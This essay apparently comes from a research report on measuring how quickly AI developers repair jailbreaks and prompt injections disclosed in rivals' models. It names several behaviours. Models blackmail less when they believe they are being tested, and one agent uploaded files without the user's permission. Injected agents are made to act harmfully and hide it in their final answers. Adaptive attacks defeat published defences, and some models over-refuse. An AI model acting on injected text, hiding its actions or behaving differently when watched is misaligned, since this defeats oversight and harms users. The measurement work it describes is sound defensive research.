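Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) announced a paper by 34 authors that recommended a central body to coordinate disclosure. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a body could route reports through subscriptions, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3". A log of those deliveries would show when each developer received each report.

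FLARE-AI, the reporting form from Longpre and colleagues, became available in July 2026. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that a reporter fills in six required fields and can send the result to several developers, incident databases and security bodies at once. One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to CMU, which houses the center, a recipient can fix the flaw itself or coordinate repairs among vendors. If reporters used this route regularly, CERT/CC would have a notification date for each vendor it contacted. But participation is voluntary, and reporters can also download a report and deliver it themselves, which would leave no central record.

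Abraham and Bucknall focus on the end date. They propose requiring developers to log any change to their filters, system prompts or routing within a fixed period. Larger shifts in behaviour would require updated documentation or a new safety evaluation. The filter log would help most in measuring the lag, because the probes described above are weakest on filters.

Existing legal duties to report incidents would do little to supply the missing dates. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an example of emerging incident-reporting rules. They use "incident" only for events that have already happened, so a researcher's private report of a jailbreak that nobody has misused might not qualify. Even if an event did qualify, the report would give the date of the failure at one company, but not when its rivals heard about it or when they fixed the same weakness.

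Companies have taken some voluntary steps since Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and introduced a new process for reporting such cases. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quoted Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, who called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it was internal and voluntary. Still, the disclosure provides a public date from which a tester could measure rivals' response to those six cases.

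The Frontier Model Forum has also published a draft system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes its four scores, each from zero to three, for how much capability the jailbreak adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Business Standard's *Explained* presents it as a common method that should help developers identify which vulnerabilities need attention. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

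None of the four scores is a date, so the system would support time-to-fix records but not replace them. A jailbreak scores zero for capability if it offers nothing beyond what existing tools can do. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak could get a lower score in 2028 than in 2026, so anyone comparing repair times for "critical" jailbreaks across years would need to know when the Forum's members rated each one.

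### Objections to publishing the dates

Publishing that a jailbreak has gone unfixed for six months could direct attackers to a vulnerable model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is useful while a fix is under way. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow a general account after a fix or a reasonable period. A public record of dates could omit the method. It would still reveal which companies were slow, but FAR.AI's leaderboard already shows attackers which models are easiest to break.

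Liability is a harder problem because it discourages companies from creating the record. If someone uses a jailbreak to cause harm, a dated report in the developer's files could help a victim prove that the company knew about the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that fear of liability could deter developers from documenting risks, and suggest that it may partly explain why reports go unanswered. If they are right, a voluntary scheme would miss the slowest companies, which have the most to lose from an accurate date. A legal duty to acknowledge reports would prevent companies from opting out, but they might then argue harder over what counts as a report.

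Companies also have commercial reasons to keep changes private. A detailed log of updates might show competitors how a product works or reveal that a provider had switched to a cheaper version. But publishing only the date on which a safety filter changed would reveal very little. Some companies that host other developers' models already disclose much more. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model, and Replicate gives each version an identifier that lets a customer confirm that nothing has changed. These examples show that such disclosure is technically possible, but OpenAI and Google may have more to lose from it because, unlike these hosts, they have leading models of their own to protect.

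Publishing the dates could also change how companies behave. A developer that wanted its recorded time to fix to be short could block the exact prompt in a report and close the case the same day, even though the underlying method still worked. Abraham and Bucknall expect a similar problem with any fixed threshold for disclosure, because companies would optimise for the tests behind it. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving trusted outsiders access to private ones, though they doubt either would eliminate the problem.

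## Whether passing a published test means the failure is fixed

A developer can pass a published test by blocking a single prompt, so whether the failure counts as fixed depends on how hard the tester tries to reproduce it.

### Three levels of fix

The shallowest fix stops only the published input. A better one also stops close variants, such as rewordings or new combinations of the same techniques. The most thorough fix repairs the underlying weakness, so that an attacker who studies the defence and keeps adjusting the attack still fails. Early tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from two studies described above, show how much these kinds of fix can differ.

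| Level of fix | What the tester runs | Result for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Published prompts, unchanged | Success fell from 67.1% in June to 10.3% |
| Close variants | Light rewordings of those prompts | The most effective prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7% |
| Underlying weakness | A method that writes new prompts for each model | Success stayed above 80% |

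The studies used different questions, so only the broad pattern is comparable. If halving the success rate counts as a fix, OpenAI had fixed the failure on the published prompts by 6 November 2023, but not yet at the other two levels.

The lag can't get shorter as testing moves from the exact prompt to variants to adaptive attacks, as long as the variants include the original prompt and the adaptive attacker may start from it. A tester who runs only published prompts therefore reports the shortest of the three lags. It makes sense to report all three, for example "under 30 days for the exact prompt, 90 to 180 days for variants, more than 365 days for adaptive attacks".

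FAR.AI's jailbreak tests measure the middle level because they put known techniques into fresh prompts. *AI Security Leaderboard* counts an attack as static even if a language model rewrites the prompt once without seeing the target's answer. FAR.AI calls an attack dynamic, or adaptive, when it queries the target repeatedly and changes in response. The test included no dynamic attacks, so the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence of a fix at the middle level only.

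### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers have often claimed to have fixed a failure thoroughly after only limited testing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

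They kept each defence's original test tasks where they could and changed the attacker. They had four kinds of attack to choose from:

- optimisation that uses the model's internal calculations;
- reinforcement learning, in which a second model learns to write better attacks from the scores of earlier ones;
- an automated search that alters and recombines promising prompts;
- people, recruited through an online competition with more than 500 participants.

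They picked the kind of attack most likely to succeed against each defence, and checked the successful ones by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring system.

Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on what its user asked. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. The automated search raised the rates above 95% for both, and human competitors found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A third defence, RPO, adds an instruction that its designers had optimised against known jailbreaks, but attacks found with reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time.

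Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked on models with these three defences and those that worked on the same models without them. The defences had blocked a particular set of prompts and left the weakness almost as it was. A rival that adopted Spotlighting after reading about prompt injection would have appeared to fix the failure, with an attack success rate of 1%, while remaining open to anyone willing to search for new attacks.

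None of the 12 defences in the study was robust, including those that train the model on examples of attacks, which might be expected to teach it something more general.

These results are strong evidence against claims based on static tests, but they don't show that deep fixes are impossible. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, whereas the developers with the best results on FAR.AI's leaderboard combine several. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in a day. By that standard, raising the cost of a jailbreak from $58 to $14,000 is not a fix, though a government worried about amateurs might still value it highly.

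A tester can accommodate both positions by giving the adaptive attacker the same budget on every test date, such as 1,000 queries or $500. The deepest lag then ends when the attack stops working within that budget. The result applies only to attackers with that budget, and a larger one would probably give a longer lag.

### How prompt injections moved between models

The lag concerns failures that several developers share, so a tester needs to know whether an attack found on one company's model works on another's. The largest body of evidence comes from Gray Swan's competition on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios for agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. To count, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and, in nearly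 all scenarios, also hide it from the user in its final answer.

Of the 271,588 distinct attempts on the 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

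| Attacks that had broken | How often they worked on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, above 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that beat a robust model usually beat weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weaker models seldom beat robust ones. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), highlights the same asymmetry. The pattern holds across the whole table, though the top row is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt a trick that worked on one model to the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

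The choice of attack can therefore determine whether there is a lag to measure. If a researcher publishes an injection that works on Qwen, Anthropic's models will probably resist it, and Anthropic will have nothing to fix. An injection that works on Claude Opus 4.5 will probably work on most rivals, so a tester can time all the affected developers' fixes from the same day. A study that mixed the two kinds of attack without saying so could make the developers of the most resistant models look quick to fix failures their models never had.

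Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that worked, with small edits, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that blocked one of the template's 63 recorded versions would have stopped that exact input and little else.

In the rerun, the 2,679 attacks also succeeded less often on Google's newer model, falling from 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is biased in Google's favour, because the researchers chose some of the attacks for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for having worked on Gemini 3 Pro. They took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all 369 worked again on the old model and none worked on the new one, leaving them out would still give 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google therefore improved against this fixed set even on the least favourable assumption, but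 the rerun doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would have fared against people attacking it directly.

Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT families, up to half failed. If an attack works on an unchanged model half the time, a tester who saw it succeed in March and tries it once in September has a 50% chance of recording a fix that never happened. With five tries, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 3%.

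The competition tested models rather than the products that companies sell. The organisers asked developers to switch off any filters they normally run alongside the model, and most models ran without extended reasoning. A developer that repaired this failure with a filter would therefore get no credit in such a test. Dziemian and colleagues argue that the lasting solution lies in the system around the model, which could restrict what an agent may do and keep untrusted material from steering it. An injection might then still fool the model but achieve nothing. The model's answer alone could look like a failure, so a tester would have to check whether the harmful action happened.

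Gray Swan also gave each participating developer only the attacks on that developer's own models and on open-weight models, while the British and American government institutes received the full set. Google would have received the injections that broke Gemini but not those that broke Claude, even though the Claude injections would probably have taught it more. If the organisers tell only one developer about an injection, there is no common starting date from which to measure the lag.

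### Test settings that change the result

A rival can appear to improve because the tester changed the settings. The setting with the largest effect is whether the attacker gets one message or a whole conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models both ways. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adjust to earlier answers.

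| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

With an endpoint of 10%, GPT-5.4 passes the single-prompt test and fails the multi-turn test, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite does the opposite. The gaps between each model's two results are far larger than sampling error, which is about 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4's multi-turn figure, or somewhat more because several attacks came from the same conversation. But the tests covered different lists of topics, so allowing more turns doesn't fully explain the gaps. The different topics may be why Nova 2 Lite did better on the multi-turn test, which ought to be harder.

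Conley and Chang also ran Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. Someone who tested with reasoning off in March and on in September would see the rate halve and might announce that xAI had fixed the failure, even if the company had done nothing in between. If a company instead made the faster mode its default, a retest could wrongly suggest that the failure had worsened. In the Gray Swan rerun, reasoning made much less difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2, where 30% of injections succeeded with it and 35% without, so a correction worked out on one model may not fit another.

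Even an ordinary system prompt can make a jailbreak more successful. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three jailbreak methods on seven small open-weight models. They wrote each attack against a model with no special instructions, then sent the identical attack to the same model with one of five system prompts that gave it a personality, such as conscientious or outgoing, and didn't mention safety. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one personality made the attack more successful.

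In the most extreme case, the attack success rate on a version of Llama 2 rose from 2% to 58%. With another attack method on Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 54% to 2%. No personality was consistently safer across models and attacks. Harmful requests made without an attack never succeeded under any of the prompts, so a test of plain requests would not have revealed the difference.

Park and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 that are far smaller than today's leading ones, and they tested no commercial services. Newer models may be steadier. But companies can rewrite system prompts without announcing it, and a tester who uses the programming interface may be testing the model with no system prompt. A series of results is trustworthy only if the tester sets the system prompt where the service allows it and records which services don't.

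### When the benchmark itself changes

Organisations that run benchmarks revise them, usually for good reasons. MLCommons has produced three versions of its jailbreak benchmark. Version 0.5 introduced the comparison between plain and attacked requests. Version 0.7 set out a method for classifying attacks and tested no models. Version 1.0 ran the full process on eight open-weight models, with 264 harmful requests and new rules for judging the answers. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the next version will change the human labelling, the selection of models, the automated judges and the range of attacks.

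If a developer's gap between attacked and plain requests shrank from 20 points in one version of the benchmark to 10 in the next, the developer might have improved, or the attacks might have been easier or the judge stricter. The list of models also changes. MLCommons chooses them by recent downloads, and two of the ten it picked for version 1.0 dropped out when the company hosting them changed its service. A rival's model could leave the benchmark before anyone saw whether its developer had fixed the failure, and the lag would then be censored.

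Of the things that can change a test result, the judge that scores the answers is the least visible. MLCommons found that language models acting as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. It also failed to reproduce some published success rates, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as success. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, while others require a real attempt or an answer that achieves the harmful purpose.

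Under the new MLCommons rules, judges score from 0 to 2 how far an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and separately score how much usable help it gives. An answer can condemn an act and still explain how to do it. A separate document lists which combinations of scores count as violations. If MLCommons changes the threshold, it can recalculate old results from the stored scores without collecting new answers from the models.

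Stored answers also solve much of the wider problem. Suppose an old judge measured a rival's failure rate at 40% in March, and a new judge measures it at 15% in September. Before announcing a fix, the tester can have the new judge score the March answers. If the new judge puts their failure rate at 18%, the rival has improved by only 3 points, and the other 22 points of the drop came from changing the judge. This works even if the developer has withdrawn the March model, but only if the tester kept every answer.

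### When models train on the test

Developers may train their models on a published test, either deliberately or because they collected it by accident with other text from the web. MLCommons warns that developers can train against open prompts and optimise against open judges, which raises scores without making a model more robust. MLCommons therefore keeps its attacks secret.

A developer that trains on a failure published by a rival is doing what disclosure is supposed to encourage, so this is not simply cheating. But its model may learn the published examples without learning to resist the attack more generally. To check, a tester can write private variants of the published attack, confirm on the day of disclosure that both sets work about equally well on the model, and test both again later. Suppose each set succeeds 60% of the time at first, and six months later the published set succeeds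 3% of the time and the private set 28%. The developer has more than halved the model's exposure to the failure, but a tester with only the published set would have concluded that the failure was almost gone.

Private variants stop being private once a tester sends them to a commercial service, because the developer may keep a copy. MLCommons left closed models out of version 1.0 partly for this reason, since it controls what happens to the prompts when it tests open-weight models. This protects the test but excludes most of the developers whose lags people want to know. Testers can instead use each batch of variants only once. Gray Swan does something similar. According to Dziemian, it holds back part of its attack data and plans a new competition each quarter, with new scenarios and current models.

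New scenarios prevent contamination but make rounds harder to compare, because the new scenarios may be easier or harder than the old ones. An old open-weight model can serve as a fixed reference, since a downloaded copy doesn't change. Suppose the success rate of attacks on a rival's model falls from 60% to 30% between two rounds, while the rate for the reference model falls from 50% to 40%. Evidently the new attacks were easier to withstand or the judge was stricter. If this lowered both models' rates by the same proportion, the rival's rate would have fallen to 48% without any change to its model. The real improvement is then from 48% to 30%, which is less than a halving. This adjustment is rough, because the new attacks may work better against one model than the other. Using several reference models would make it more reliable.

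### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can produce a good score without any contamination. In a variant of its 2025 blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real situation before acting. The model blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in an evaluation. The difference is large enough to matter, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the restraint, since a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its behaviour.

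It matters for the lag because a newer model may simply be better at spotting tests. Take those two rates as fixed, and suppose one version of a model recognises a test in 20% of runs and the next version in 80%. The measured blackmail rate would be

0.2 × 6.5% + 0.8 × 55.1% = 45.4% for the older version

0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1% = 16.2% for the newer one

The failure rate falls by almost two thirds, which meets an endpoint that requires a halving. But both versions of the model would behave identically in a situation they took to be real.

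This is a smaller problem for jailbreaks than for failures such as blackmail or reward hacking. A model that refuses because a prompt looks like an attack will also refuse a real attacker who sends the same prompt, so the test result applies to actual use. Blackmail and reward hacking can arise without an attacker during ordinary work, where nothing resembles a test, so good behaviour in an artificial scenario may not show how the model behaves there. For these failures, a tester should make the scenarios as close as possible to real tasks and report how often the model mentions being tested. A falling failure rate is weak evidence of a fix if those mentions rose over the same period. Even without such mentions, the model may have recognised the test.

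### Controls for a repeated test

A tester can guard against most of these errors by running two sets of attacks on each date. One is a frozen set, with the same prompts, judge and settings every time, which makes results comparable across dates but gradually becomes less useful as developers learn it. The other is a fresh batch of private variants, tried on the rival and on the reference models. If the attacks' success rate falls equally on both sets, the rival has probably fixed more than the published examples. If it falls only on the frozen set, the fix is shallow or the test has leaked. An adaptive attack with a fixed budget is too expensive to run monthly, but a tester could add one at the start and end of the study and whenever a rival first passes the less expensive tests.

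The tester should also choose a small grid of settings in advance, such as reasoning on and off, one turn and several, and two or three common system prompts, and run the whole grid on every test date. For Grok 4.1 Fast, this would have produced two separate series, neither showing a repair. For a judgement about safety, the endpoint should apply to the worst setting that ordinary users can reach, because an attacker can choose it. An average across settings could hide a mode that still fails most of the time.

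The tester also has to check that the rival's model is still useful. Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same harmful requests asked plainly. MLCommons suggests several explanations, including that the models really were robust or that they couldn't understand the altered prompts. Another is that they refused anything in the form of a jailbreak, whatever it asked for, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023.

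Two sets of harmless requests can show whether a model passes the test by refusing too much. One contains ordinary questions, including some on sensitive subjects such as chemistry homework. The other puts harmless questions inside the published attack. If refusals rise on the first set, the developer has made the model safer partly by making it less helpful. If they rise only on the second, legitimate users lose little, but the model has probably learned to recognise the form of the attack, and a differently disguised version may still work. With 500 requests in each set and a refusal rate of about 5%, the standard error is roughly 1 percentage point, so a tester could reliably detect an increase of 4 or 5 points. Undoing an unpopular restriction may bring the failure back, so it's worth continuing to run the attack after the refusal rate returns to normal.

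## Whether the disclosure caused the rival's improvement

A rival's model may improve after a disclosure for unrelated reasons. The rival may have found the failure itself, spent more on safety in general, bought the same filter as other developers, or responded to a new law. Users are equally safe in each case. But anyone who claims that developers learn from each other's failures, or that a clearing house would help them do so, needs evidence that the improvement would have been smaller or later without the disclosure.

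### Independent discovery

Sociologists and historians have long argued that several people tend to make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Merton (1963) noted that scientists, lawyers, inventors and others had been pointing this out for a century and a half, so the idea is itself an example. University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains his reasoning with the case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left behind many discoveries that nobody knew of and that other people later made independently. If several people can make a discovery, it can't depend on one exceptional mind. Merton concluded that every discovery is in principle a multiple one, and that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

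If Merton was right, and if AI failures are like scientific discoveries, rivals would eventually have found most published failures anyway. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy cites examples such as the nearly simultaneous patent applications for the telephone, and mentions a 1922 list of almost 150 cases. Such a list can't show how common independent discovery is, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work. Their results supported Merton's core argument but not his mathematical model, which assumed a Poisson distribution, the pattern chance produces when every discovery is equally easy to make. The real distribution had a long tail, with a few discoveries made many times.

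Software flaws are closer to AI failures, and two studies from 2017 estimated how often two parties find the same one. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a Harvard study, examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four open-source products. Two different parties had reported 12.7% of them, with shares ranging from 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), from the research organisation RAND, used data on 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group that RAND treated as a stand-in for a government. It measured what share of the flaws the group had kept secret were found and made public by other people.

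| Flaws | Within one month | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Harvard) | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android (Harvard) | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Secret stockpile (RAND) | not given | 0.87% | 5.7% |

The RAND figure rises to 40% over the full 14 years, so neither study has a single rediscovery rate that applies to every time period.

### Why the two estimates differ

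The Harvard study counted any flaw that two parties reported to the software's maker, while the RAND study counted a flaw only if it came from one private collection and became public. The studies probably also covered different kinds of flaws, because a group that collects exploits for use in operations has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, whereas anyone hoping for a reward can report flaws to Google.

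The RAND method also pushes short-term figures down. RAND divided the 14 years into intervals, calculated the share of the stockpile that became public in each, and took the median. Four quarters at 0.87% add up to about 3.4% a year, but RAND found 5.7% when it used one-year intervals. The gap probably arises because few flaws in a small stockpile become public in a typical quarter. In a blog post, Böck raised a different objection, that companies can choose whether to share such data. If they share only when they expect to like the answer, the published estimates will be biased.

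The Harvard study's rate of duplicate reports is too low because the researchers could see a second report only until the maker released a patch, after which people have little reason to report the flaw again. The rate in the study's first version was too high because it included invalid duplicates, some of them filed by Google's automated testing software. Removing them lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

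Even the corrected figures may include discoveries that were not independent. Herr and colleagues give the example of two well-known researchers who had published flaws in one part of Microsoft's security software. Anyone following their work would know it was a good place to look for more. The same problem would arise in AI if a company read about a jailbreak of Claude, searched its own model for something similar and reported a discovery of its own. Its staff would have done the work, but they would have known where to look because of the disclosure.

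### What the estimates mean for AI

Neither study measured how often a company finds a failure in its own product that someone else has found in a rival's, so their rates are a rough guide at best. The rate for handwritten jailbreaks shared online is probably closer to Harvard's figures or above them, and the rate for attacks that take specialists weeks to develop is probably closer to RAND's. If rivals fixed 60% of published failures within a year, independent discovery at either study's rate would explain less than half of the fixes.

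An average also doesn't show how much failures differ. About 20% of rediscovered Chrome flaws had two or more later finders, compared with about 6% expected by chance if all the flaws had been equally easy to find. For Android, the figures were about 30% and about 12%. Some flaws are evidently much easier to find than others, the same long tail that Li and colleagues found in science. A rival would probably have found an obvious jailbreak within weeks even without the disclosure, but might never have found an obscure one.

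A quick fix isn't good evidence that the rival learned from the disclosure, because the rival may have found the failure independently. More than 60% of the rediscoveries of flaws in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years, and then two teams found it within days of each other. If one team had published and the other had fixed its own copy the next day, an observer would have credited the publication for the fix. Held-back attacks give better evidence because they measure how often rivals fix failures that nobody has told them about.

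### General progress in capability and safety

A newer model might resist a published attack simply because it is more capable and better understands the attacker's aim. Davies said many people once expected greater capability to solve the problem. Using models from a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, he compared each model's resistance to attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The more capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but the trend was small compared with the 40-fold increase in the time the institute's experts needed to break a leading system.

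Davies called GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The trend may also overstate capability's contribution, because companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on protecting them. The gap he found between biological misuse and other harmful requests doesn't have that problem, because general capability can't explain a difference within a single model. The gap supports his view that the gains came mainly from companies' investment.

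An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), tested the point on many more kinds of failure by asking whether scores on safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and reduced them to one capability score per model, which explained about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated.

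| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ANLI | Misleading language questions | 81.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −31.4% |
| TAP | Automated jailbreaks in plain language | −42.8% |
| GCG | Automated jailbreaks using computed text | −28.4% |

A developer could therefore improve on TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model, and a tester could mistake that for a response to a published failure. More capable models did slightly worse against jailbreaks. With 26 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 20 percentage points, so only the correlation for the TAP attack is clearly different from zero. The safest conclusion is that greater capability did not make models harder to jailbreak in 2024.

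The pattern seems to have lasted. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both flagship models when they did badly on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The loss of protection between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is also hard to attribute to capability, since a minor update is unlikely to make a model less capable. General capability is therefore a weak alternative explanation when a jailbreak stops working. Spending on safety is a much stronger one, because a company that builds better filters for its own reasons will stop many attacks, including some that a competitor recently published.

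Whether general progress is a problem can depend on how the failure is measured. Ren and colleagues tested two ways to score whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a standard knowledge test, while a score that isolated errors in confidence had a correlation of only 20.1%. They considered the Brier score suitable for comparing techniques on one model but highly misleading across models. Before timing the repair of a new failure, a tester could check how closely its measure tracks capability across a few dozen existing models. If the failure becomes rarer as models become more capable, some improvement will come without anyone having learned from the disclosure.

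### Shared suppliers, staff and outside pressure

Developers could also improve together because they use the same testing company, buy the same training data, or hire engineers from one another, who bring their knowledge with them. If a supplier reads about a jailbreak and adds it to the tests it runs for every client, the disclosure still caused the improvement, though indirectly. But if the supplier had already planned to sell all its clients a better filter that spring, it would be wrong to attribute the filter's effect to the disclosure.

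Staff moves are harder to deal with, because an engineer who knows how one company stopped an attack can help another stop it, whether or not anyone publishes the attack. An outsider would see only that the new employer's model improved. It would help to test whether the model also resists attacks that only the former employer knew about, but few outsiders could do that.

A law or a scandal can push every company to improve at once. In FAR.AI's test, all four developers did best in biology. A shared fear of biological weapons, and of being blamed for one, would produce that result even if no company had read another's findings. A scandal can also be part of the disclosure's effect. If newspapers report one company's failure, customers ask its rivals whether they have the same problem, and the rivals improve in response, then the disclosure caused the improvement even though the rivals learned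 nothing technical from it. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to measure the whole effect of making a failure public or only the effect of the technical information.

### Comparing published and held-back attacks

Independent discovery, safety spending and outside pressure would all tend to reduce the success of unpublished attacks too. A tester can therefore publish some attacks, withhold others of similar difficulty, and compare how much each group's success rate falls. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

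In a hypothetical case, published and held-back attacks both succeed 60% of the time against a rival's model on the day of disclosure. Six months later, the published attacks succeed 20% of the time and the held-back attacks 45%.

effect of disclosure = (60 − 20) − (60 − 45) = 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points

The 15-point fall in the held-back group estimates how much the published group would have fallen without the disclosure. A tester who looked only at the published attacks would have attributed the whole 40-point fall to the disclosure.

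The estimate has a wide margin of error because it combines four measured rates. With 100 independent attempts per rate, the standard error is 9.4 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 43 points. With 400 per rate, the interval runs from 16 to 34. Because repeated attempts with one attack aren't independent, ten attacks tried 40 times each are better than one attack tried 400 times.

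Both groups should also start at about the same success rate. Suppose the held-back attacks had instead fallen from 30% to 15%. Subtracting that 15-point fall from the published attacks' 40-point fall still attributes 25 points to the disclosure. But the held-back rate has halved, and if the published rate would also have halved without disclosure, from 60% to 30%, the disclosure accounts for only the remaining 10 points of its fall to 20%. The data don't show which calculation is right. The two calculations agree when both groups start at 60%.

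### When the comparison gives the wrong answer

The method underestimates the disclosure's effect if the rival's fix also stops held-back attacks. Suppose 10 of the 15 points came from a filter that the rival built in response to the published attacks. Without the disclosure, the success rate would have fallen by only 5 points, so the true effect on the published attacks was 35 points, not 25. If the filter had reduced both groups to 20%, the estimated effect would be zero, even though the fix would have been more thorough.

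The tester can still give a range. The effect lies between 25 and 40 points if, without the disclosure, the published attacks' success rate would not have risen and would have fallen no further than the held-back attacks' rate did. The tester can narrow this range by using two held-back groups, one of close relatives of the published attacks and one of attacks that work in quite different ways. A fall only among the close relatives suggests that the fix spread to them, while an equal fall in both groups suggests general progress.

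Unequal trends before the disclosure can instead make its estimated effect too large. Suppose that in the six months before publication the success rate of the published attacks fell from 75% to 60%, while that of the held-back attacks fell from 65% to 60%. The published group's rate fell by 10 points more. If that difference continued after publication, 10 of the 25 points would have come without the disclosure, leaving an estimated effect of 15 points.

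Published and unpublished attacks would probably follow different trends even without the disclosure, because researchers don't choose at random what to publish. They may publish an attack when it has begun to circulate or after the affected company has fixed it. They may also pick the attack that did best in a small trial, and some of its success will have been luck that disappears on a retest. To address this, researchers can collect the attacks first and then choose at random which to publish. Randomization doesn't guarantee equal trends between two small groups, but it removes the researchers' preferences as a cause of any difference.

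### Designs that give stronger evidence

A researcher who plans to warn several developers privately can warn them in random order. Suppose a failure affects six developers. The researcher tells three of them, chosen at random, on 1 March, tests all six models at the end of April, and tells the other three on 1 May. A new law or a burst of press coverage in April would reach both groups, so it would not explain why the three developers told first had improved more.

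One such experiment can't prove much. There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so if the warning had no effect, the chance that the three told first would also be the three that improved most is 1 in 20. If the researcher repeats the experiment with a second failure and a new draw, the chance of getting this result both times is 1 in 400. The comparison should stop on 1 May, because developers told in March may still be improving after that, which makes them a poor baseline for the ones told later.

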